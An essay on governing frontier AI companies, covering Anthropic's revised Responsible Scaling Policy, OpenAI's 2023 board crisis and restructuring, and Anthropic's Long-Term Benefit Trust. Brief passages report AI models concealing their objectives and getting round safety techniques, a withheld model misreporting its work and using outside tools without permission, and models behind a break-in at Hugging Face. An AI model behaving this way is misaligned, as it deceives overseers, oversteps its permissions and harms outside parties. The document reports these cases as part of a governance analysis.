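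Reputation might be enough without trustees. Suppose the company faces the same choice with every new model, and nobody trusts it again after a broken promise. Cheating then gains 8 once and loses 2 on every later model, so a company that cares at least 80% as much about the next model as about this one will keep its word. But this fails if the company thinks this model may be the last one that matters. When Anthropic announced a delay in November 2026, a reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) did not expect Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fake a pause "unless we are potentially in the endgame", meaning the last few months before superintelligence. A broken promise would probably do the most harm in those months.

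Now suppose trust is worth only 5. The company gets 5 if it binds itself and 8 if it doesn't, so it never wants to bind itself. Suppose also that releasing the model does 15 of harm to people outside the company, which is more than the 3 the company gains. This harm is an externality rather than a problem of keeping promises, because the company has no reason to make a promise. The company won't prevent the harm by giving up a decision that it is happy with.

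The value of a release can also change. If it rises from 8 to 12, a company that values trust at 10 no longer wants to bind itself. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the quarter before, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). More capable models tend to be more profitable and more dangerous, so companies may lose interest in binding themselves just when the public would most like them to.

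Founders who care about outsiders complicate this. Suppose they count harm to others at two thirds of its full size. Releasing the model is then worth 8 − 10 = −2 to them, so they would rather hold it back. They may worry that later shareholders, who count none of the harm, will release it, and a trust lets them restrain those shareholders in advance. Self-imposed independence can therefore reduce an externality, but only if a company's founders already cared about outsiders and investors will put in money on those terms.

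### Making the company pay

The usual way to correct an externality is to charge the company for the harm. If it had to pay the full 15, releasing the model would be worth −7 to it, and it would hold back even without a promise. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but doesn't think it is enough, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points.

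One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has. Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Suppose a company of that size releases a model with a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can lose at most $1.5 trillion, so its own expected loss is $15 billion. Insurance may not cover the rest. Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

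That warning appeared in the prospectus, which informs investors of the risks to their money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to everyone else and wants a second prospectus for the public. The omission is unsurprising in a document written for investors, but a director who relied on it would learn much more about the company's possible losses than about anyone else's.

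Nobody can directly observe how much trust is worth to a real company, but Anthropic's leaders and critics both think it is worth a good deal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became interested in the practice after a few candidates told them so. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a protest published the day before the share sale, accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Amodei and the statement's signatories agree that the reputation helps Anthropic but disagree about whether the company deserves it.

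But a reputation for care is different from a specific promise to stop. Investors evidently didn't need Anthropic's promise to pause, since the company raised more than $81 billion in the share sale nine months after withdrawing that promise.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy set out safeguards for each level of dangerous ability and called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as covering development and deployment. A revision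 in October 2024 kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, dropped it. The policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals.

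| Situation | Before February 2026, if safeguards were inadequate | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival is close | Pause | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every rival that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that it is safe | Pause | Delay until Anthropic's protection is at least as good as theirs |
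| Some rivals have such models and weak safeguards | Pause | No promise to delay |

The last row matters most, because Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In that situation, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating much of the danger anyway, they need the approval of the board and the company's trust. This requirement makes it harder to use rivals as an excuse, but the board can change the policy without the trust's approval, though it must consult the trust first.

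In a post the same day, Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, that the federal government had moved slowly and put competitiveness first, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the stricter safeguards. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic emphasises a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member contrasting the new flexibility with being tied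 "to the mast", an image Conti-Brown also uses.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping the promise only partly fit the theory of time inconsistency, which doesn't depend on new information. Anthropic seems to have discovered later that the thresholds were ambiguous, but it says it recognised in 2023 that the strictest levels would be hard to meet alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it had to meet them. It also dropped the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. That gave people some warning, which they would not have had if Anthropic had broken the promise on the day of a release. But employees who had joined partly because of the promise couldn't get back the years they had worked there.

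Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw a broken commitment, and some decided that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The public in the invented example responds the same way once it understands the company's incentives. In November the MisAnthropic Statement said that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and was "not a safe AI company". In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that led the effort, called the company's attempt to build self-improving AI reckless. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, including Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize for work on contracts.

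Anthropic did weaken its pledge to pause, as charged, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", since it announced the new policy publicly and explained the change. The new policy also added a requirement to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

Anthropic's ability to change its policy without notice is a bigger problem than any single revision. Repealing a central bank's independence takes months, so the public has warning. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect. It put three more versions into effect between 2 April and 26 May. McCallum's objection to contracts for central banks applies more strongly here, because the company both makes the promise and can rewrite it.

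Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Only the company knows what it believes, so outsiders could not tell whether it had kept that promise.

### Rivals

A central bank is the only issuer of its currency, so if the Bank of England keeps inflation low, no competitor can inflate the pound. Where currencies do compete, careless issuers tend to lose users, because inflation hurts the people who hold the currency, and they can switch to dollars. With AI, customers get the benefits of a powerful model while other people bear much of the risk, so customers have less reason to leave a careless company.

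In the invented example, releasing the model causes harm of 15. If the company holds back but a rival releases a similar model with probability q, the expected harm prevented is only 15(1 − q). That is 12 if q is 0.2, but 3 if q is 0.8. Several rivals can make q high even if each is fairly careful. If three rivals each have an independent 40% chance of releasing such a model, the chance that at least one does is 78%, and the expected harm prevented is about 3.2. With five rivals, it is about 1.2.

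When trust is worth 5, the company loses 3 by holding back. Even if it cared about outsiders as much as itself, it would then hold back only if q were below 0.8. Independent trustees with excellent motives might therefore approve a dangerous release because they expect a rival to do the same harm anyway.

Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to itself. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that Anthropic would slow down only together with the whole industry. The exception is that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees, even if other companies don't. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to build better ones.

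The prospectus made the same distinction that Amodei (2026) had made in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, between what a company could do alone and what companies had to do together. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, but he wrote that limits on the speed of progress needed coordination among companies, and that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult without government support. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products can raise problems under competition law, even when they are meant to benefit the public.

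On 30 November, a month after Anthropic filed the prospectus, Amodei announced that the company had, on its own, postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. He said it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from model-building to safety and security. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

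This is evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for one company to hold back. If investors were reacting to the delay, they may have thought the trust it earned was worth more than the lost time. But one morning's share price isn't enough to establish that. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, which may have excited investors more than the delay did. Amodei also used the announcement to ask for rules that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

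A delay is also harder for outsiders to check than a change in a central bank's interest rate, which is public, because few people can see what a company's computers are doing. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

Amodei's proposals give a rough measure of how much competition limits self-restraint. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). So the company is voluntarily accepting about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

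### Whether stopping alone is a bad bet

A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. He gave a hypothetical in which there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. If somebody is going to do it anyway, he argued, Anthropic should continue.

The conclusion depends on how likely a rival is to build the technology if Anthropic stops. Suppose that nothing goes wrong if nobody builds it, and ignore the benefits that people would lose. If Anthropic stopped, the chance of a good outcome would be 1 − 0.4q, where q is now the chance that a rival goes ahead. This chance is above 80% whenever q is below one half. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is safer than its rivals. If every company believes it is the safer one, they will all race for the same reason.

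q isn't fixed either, because rivals react to what a company does. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its own. Amodei concedes that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks even the best companies' safety standards are still far too low, which makes the race to the top a poor reason to speed up AI development. But if a company known for caution says it can't risk promising a pause, its rivals also have an excuse not to promise one.

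### Measuring safety

Even if every company wanted to bind itself, someone would have to decide what the promise required. Tucker's first condition is that legislators can specify the goal, but there is no measure of an AI model's safety comparable to the inflation rate.

Anthropic's thresholds were an attempt at a substitute, and they worked badly for biological weapons. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.

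Central bankers also have to wait a year or more for the results of their decisions, but those results eventually show up in the inflation figures. If AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, nine years in ten would still pass without one. As with financial stability, a year without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence of whether a company was careful or lucky.

Measurement may also get harder. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Statisticians don't have this problem with inflation, because recording the price of bread doesn't change it.

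A company can still promise something narrower than safety in general. Anthropic's third safety level required filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company switched them on in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. A 14-day wait is easy to define, and an evaluator with access could check that the company observed it. Similarly, a supervisor can check whether a bank meets its capital requirements, although a bank that meets them can still fail.

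Version 3.0 moves away from this kind of promise. For future models, it calls for strong arguments that the risks are contained instead of listing required controls, and Anthropic concedes that people may judge such arguments very differently. The change makes the policy easier to adapt to unforeseen dangers, but it gives trustees less to hold executives to. A few narrow rules that a company can't waive, with broader arguments required for everything else, would serve trustees better.

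Tucker also wants experts, including some outside the body, to be confident that its instruments work. Withholding a model reliably keeps the public from using it, but it is less certain what a company can achieve with the extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have been nearly useless, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He may be right, but nobody has evidence on AI delays comparable to the decades of data economists have on interest rates.

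### Choices about values

Tucker requires the public's aims to be fairly settled and the problem to be very harmful. The harm is easy to establish, at least by the companies' own account. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan reports.

People agree much less about how much risk to accept and how fast to develop AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the MisAnthropic Statement's supporters include both Guillaume Verdon (known online as Beff Jezos), who campaigns for faster technological progress, and Nate Soares, whose research institute wants the race to superintelligence halted. They could agree that Anthropic was not a safe company, but they would probably disagree about what a safe one should do.

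Delay can also harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A trustee who holds a model back for a year may delay a treatment, but approving it may expose people to an attack. An inflation target gives central bankers some guidance when their aims conflict, but trustees have no comparable guide for weighing these lives against each other.

Other decisions affect political power. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, even if those uses were lawful. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Many people may prefer Anthropic's position on surveillance to the government's, but they didn't elect Anthropic to decide.

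These are big choices about values, which Tucker would keep away from unelected officials. But people at the company already make them, and if trustees don't decide whether to release a model, executives with large shareholdings will. Tucker wants to stop legislatures from handing unelected officials choices that voters should control, whereas a company's trustees take those choices from managers and shareholders. His condition is therefore a better argument for new laws than for leaving these choices to the chief executive.

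It is also an argument for a narrow mandate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Almost any decision could fit that purpose. If trustees had to prevent only a short list of extreme harms, such as mass-casualty weapons and loss of control over models, they would make fewer contested choices and outsiders could judge their work more easily.

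### No legislature behind the mandate

Parliament gave the Bank of England its independence and can take it back. Anthropic's founders chose its purpose and its investors accepted it, but voters had no part in either decision. Making its trustees more independent of shareholders would not give voters a say, and could leave the trustees answering to nobody.

Amodei's critics raise the same problem about him. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The MisAnthropic Statement goes further and rejects what it calls an attempt "to amass power in the name of the greater good".

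Tucker's last condition is that society can reward officials with esteem, but a company's trustees could seek esteem from different groups. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its shares rose in November. Trustees who want those researchers' respect may vote differently from trustees who want investors' respect.

Anthropic largely accepts that a private arrangement is second best. In its policy, it says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. In June 2026 it wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). By November Amodei wanted the American government to have the power to halt advanced development temporarily, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic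 delays its next AI model* (2026). A government could apply this power to every company in its country, which would lower q in a way that no single company's trustees can, though it would not bind foreign rivals.

Until Congress passes such a law, many companies without a private check will in practice have no check at all on the decision to release a model. Trustees with a narrow mandate and good information would be better than that, even if they met few of Tucker's conditions. Their protections should shield them from managers and shareholders but, unlike a central banker's, should let elected legislatures overrule them easily.

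A private check on a company can also delay public regulation. Caputo recalls that OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley promoted self-regulation when they opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 partly because of such arguments. Amodei, by contrast, now wants Congress to set minimum safety rules and leave the states free to go further in most areas. He does not want compliance with those rules to shield companies from lawsuits.

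## OpenAI and the power to dismiss a chief executive

Directors can have clear legal authority over a chief executive and still be unable to use it, because the company depends on people who may not accept their decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Five days later he had his job back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

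### The original design

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in December 2015 as a non-stock corporation, so it had no shareholders who could vote out its directors. The board chose its own members and had a duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity.

By 2019 OpenAI believed that it needed more capital than it could raise in donations, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. It set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and limited how much investors could make. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. Altman said in 2020 that success might bring almost unlimited wealth, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have."

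The company's rules put the mission ahead of commercial interests. Microsoft, its largest investor, had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, but the licence excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have kept AGI off the market if it thought that was best for humanity. The nonprofit held only about 2% of the equity, so its control came mainly from its legal position.

OpenAI's directors could remove their chief executive without cause, which a president cannot do to a Federal Reserve governor. They also had no duty to maximise investors' returns, so in theory few boards have been better placed to put safety ahead of profit.

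### Five days in November 2023

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. These three outsiders needed a fourth vote for a majority, and Sutskever voted with them.

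On Friday 17 November the four dismissed Altman. They announced that he had been "not consistently candid" with the board and that this had made it harder for them to do their job, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

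Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back, but the talks failed. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati, who also wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter to the board. They threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

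Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers joined the board, with Taylor as chair. Altman did not immediately get his board seat back, and he accepted an outside investigation. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat.

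The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation. OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, said that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than worries about product safety or the company's finances. Altman then rejoined the board.

### Why the directors gave way

No court ordered the directors to reinstate Altman, and no shareholder could have dismissed them. They could have kept legal control of the company, but most of its staff might then have left.

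Many employees had a financial reason to sign the letter. Investors had been preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. For an engineer whose shares would fetch $2 million if Altman returned and $500,000 if he did not, a signature that raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point would have been worth $1,500. Signing also carried little risk, because Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who left. Employees may also have signed out of loyalty, or because everyone around them was signing, and we can't tell from the letter how many would have left.

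Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but it supplied the computing power that OpenAI needed to train and run its models, and it had a licence to OpenAI's technology. If it had also hired OpenAI's staff, it could have continued much of the work itself. Its ability to offer them jobs put it in a stronger position than a lender that can only withhold money.

Even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told senior staff that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". That might be true if the research ended with OpenAI. But if the same people were going to continue it at Microsoft, they would work under a board with an ordinary duty to shareholders, and the directors would lose any influence over the technology despite keeping their authority over OpenAI.

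A central bank is much less exposed to this. If a governor leaves and the staff follow, they can't take the currency with them.

The board's silence made its position worse, because employees had to weigh an accusation without details against a chief executive they knew. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about safety procedures. Taylor replied that the outside review had not found safety concerns behind the dismissal. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the outside directors, drawing heavily on material from Murati. So the board had evidence, whatever its quality, but did not show it to the people whose support it needed, whereas Powell won allies in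 2026 by speaking out.

### Whether a better board could have won

One view is that the directors lost through their own mistakes. They chose an interim chief executive without making sure she would support them, and they surprised the company's most important partner. They also accused Altman of dishonesty without giving an example, and did not reassure employees about the share sale.

The other view is that no board in that position could have won. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, whose analysis Caputo cites, describes the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic as attempts to shield governance from the pressure for profit and to limit the chief executive's power, but he doubts that they can restrain the profit motive. In Caputo's account of his argument, internal safeguards will not survive unless the company's basic structure includes some power that can counterbalance the chief executive.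 Caputo thinks the events at OpenAI confirmed Tallarita's argument.

That conclusion is a little too strong, because OpenAI's basic structure did give the board such a power. But the board lacked support from the people who would have to live with its decision. Better preparation might have won some of them over, particularly if the directors had been able to prove serious misconduct, such as stealing from the company. Still, Murati had supplied much of the material in Sutskever's memo and wanted Altman back anyway, so publishing the evidence might not have been enough.

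The directors' mistakes explain much of how quickly they lost. But the structure was meant for a harder case, in which the chief executive has done nothing disgraceful and the board thinks the profitable course is too dangerous. Employees with shares, investors and a partner that sells the product would then all have reasons to side with him, and I expect even a competent board would struggle.

As in Lohmann's model, an override is not a credible threat if using it would be too damaging. The board risked losing the whole company by dismissing Altman, and after everyone had seen this, later directors' threats to dismiss him would be much less credible.

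### From nonprofit control to a foundation

The dispute also set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make its business a public benefit corporation and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects, with no more control than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, objected. After negotiating with them, OpenAI completed a different plan on 28 October 2025, under which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new corporation, OpenAI Group.

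Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the result much better than the original proposal but still weaker than the structure it replaced:

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' profits | Capped | Not capped |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Nonprofit's control | Over management generally | Appoints directors and must approve safety decisions |
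| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No separate right |

The 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, which valued the whole company at $500 billion. The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. The warrant may also affect the Foundation's judgement because, as Not For Private Gain points out, it rewards rapid growth, and the same Foundation has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's old nonprofit also had a claim on extreme profits, but the warrant adds the 15-year deadline.

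The Foundation controls OpenAI Group's board through a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and also lets it remove them. Other shareholders can take part in removing directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be in favour. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. Investors would find it hard to take over the board this way, though it would become easier if new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake.

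A bigger weakness is that the two boards consist almost entirely of the same people. At first, Zico Kolter, the professor who chairs the safety committee, was the only director who sat on just the Foundation's board. To use their strongest power, the Foundation's other directors would have to remove themselves or one another from OpenAI Group's board. The attorneys general required OpenAI to name a second Foundation-only director within a year. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not done so after ten months. OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, and each ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer.

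### What the attorneys general can enforce

The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI sets out most of the conditions. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is a much clearer instruction than the usual one for directors of a public benefit corporation, who are expected to balance competing interests. The condition doesn't cover other decisions in which profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

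Under its agreement with California, OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its appointment rights. The state can hire experts to examine the change at the Foundation's expense. Senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a court in San Francisco settles disputes. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists similar commitments to Delaware and explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity.

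OpenAI can't escape these conditions as easily as Anthropic can rewrite its voluntary policy, because two elected attorneys general can sue to enforce them. Because they are elected, the public also has an indirect say, which it lacks under a purely private arrangement. But attorneys general can act only on what they find out, and OpenAI may release a model before a lawsuit is resolved.

A stock market listing would test the arrangement again. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly planning one for 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain asked it to confirm that the Foundation's appointment rights and the safety committee's powers would survive. If a dispute like that of 2023 occurred after a listing, employees would see the public share price fall within minutes of a dismissal, though those who had already sold their shares would have less to lose.

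### The safety committee's smaller power

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract gives the committee what the California agreement calls "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions. Kolter may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

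Delaying one model is much less drastic than dismissing a chief executive. Employees keep their leader and most of the value of their shares, and Microsoft keeps its supplier. The committee can therefore use this power, an override in Lohmann's terms, without threatening the company's existence.

Kolter testified about the committee's release delays at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Kolter said the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. He reported no resistance. The 2025 structure was still in force in September 2026, after his testimony.

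When OpenAI completed the restructuring, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic named Weissman calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to assert itself by dismissing Altman, though hardly in a reassuring way. Kolter's testimony also partly answers Weissman, but without the dates, reasons or length of the delays, outsiders can't tell whether the committee ever stopped a release that Altman badly wanted.

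The committee also has little help. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The break-in at Hugging Face showed why that matters. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The company took a week after the attack to recognise that its models were responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. A veto on releases would not have prevented the attack, because the models had not been released. The committee's authority also covers development, but members can use it there only if they know what is happening inside the company from week to week.

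Christiano, a new OpenAI director, joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He writes that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to make that risk acceptable. If he serves only on the Foundation's board, his appointment would satisfy Delaware's requirement for a second director who does so. Whether it would satisfy California's version is less clear, because that agreement, signed in 2025, refers to a "current" director.

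### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than the previous model about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar."

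OpenAI gave up a release that was only days or weeks away, which is good evidence that safety tests can change its plans but weaker evidence that anyone can overrule the chief executive. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to the company without naming the person or committee who made it. Under the 2025 framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his delegate, but Kolter's committee could have required the delay. Altman may have needed no persuading, since he was already calling for the industry to slow down and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

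OpenAI could settle part of this by publishing when the committee has used its powers and whether management agreed. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include this information in its first annual report on its mission, which the agreement with California requires.

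## Anthropic's trust and the power to choose directors

At OpenAI, almost the same people sit on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so the Foundation's directors could hardly dismiss the company's directors without dismissing themselves. Anthropic keeps the people who elect most of its directors separate from the directors. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who hold no equity in the company, elect a majority of the board, and in October 2026 no trustee was also a director.

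Anthropic's trustees choose the directors who supervise its managers. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the company's registration statement explicitly denies the trustees authority over strategy and day-to-day management. Their job is therefore more like a president's in nominating Federal Reserve governors than the governors' in setting interest rates.

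### A shareholder for people outside the company

Anthropic explained the trust in September 2023 with an argument about externalities. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does to them, but the general public usually has no contract with the company and so can't. The larger the harm from these externalities, the less Anthropic expects ordinary corporate rules to protect the public, and it thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology.

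As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already let its directors weigh the public's interests, but directors risked little by neglecting them. Anthropic created the trust to change directors' incentives. It described the trust as "a different kind of stockholder", one that votes for directors but doesn't profit when the share price rises.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, which has an aim instead of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT's trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance profit with its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

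Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust agreement lets the company enforce that duty, as well as groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. These are the parties most likely to complain that the trustees are too cautious. A member of the public who thinks the trustees are too lax has no right to enforce the duty. OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect, because two attorneys general can enforce its commitments on the public's behalf.

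### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Each serves one year at a time, which Morley and colleagues say ensures that their peers re-evaluate them frequently.

One year is a short term for someone who may have to resist pressure. Anthropic can't veto a trustee's reappointment, but it can tell the other trustees it would prefer someone else. They have to keep working with the company and may find it easier to replace a stubborn colleague than to defend one. A single long term would remove that risk, though it would make it harder to replace a trustee who did the job badly.

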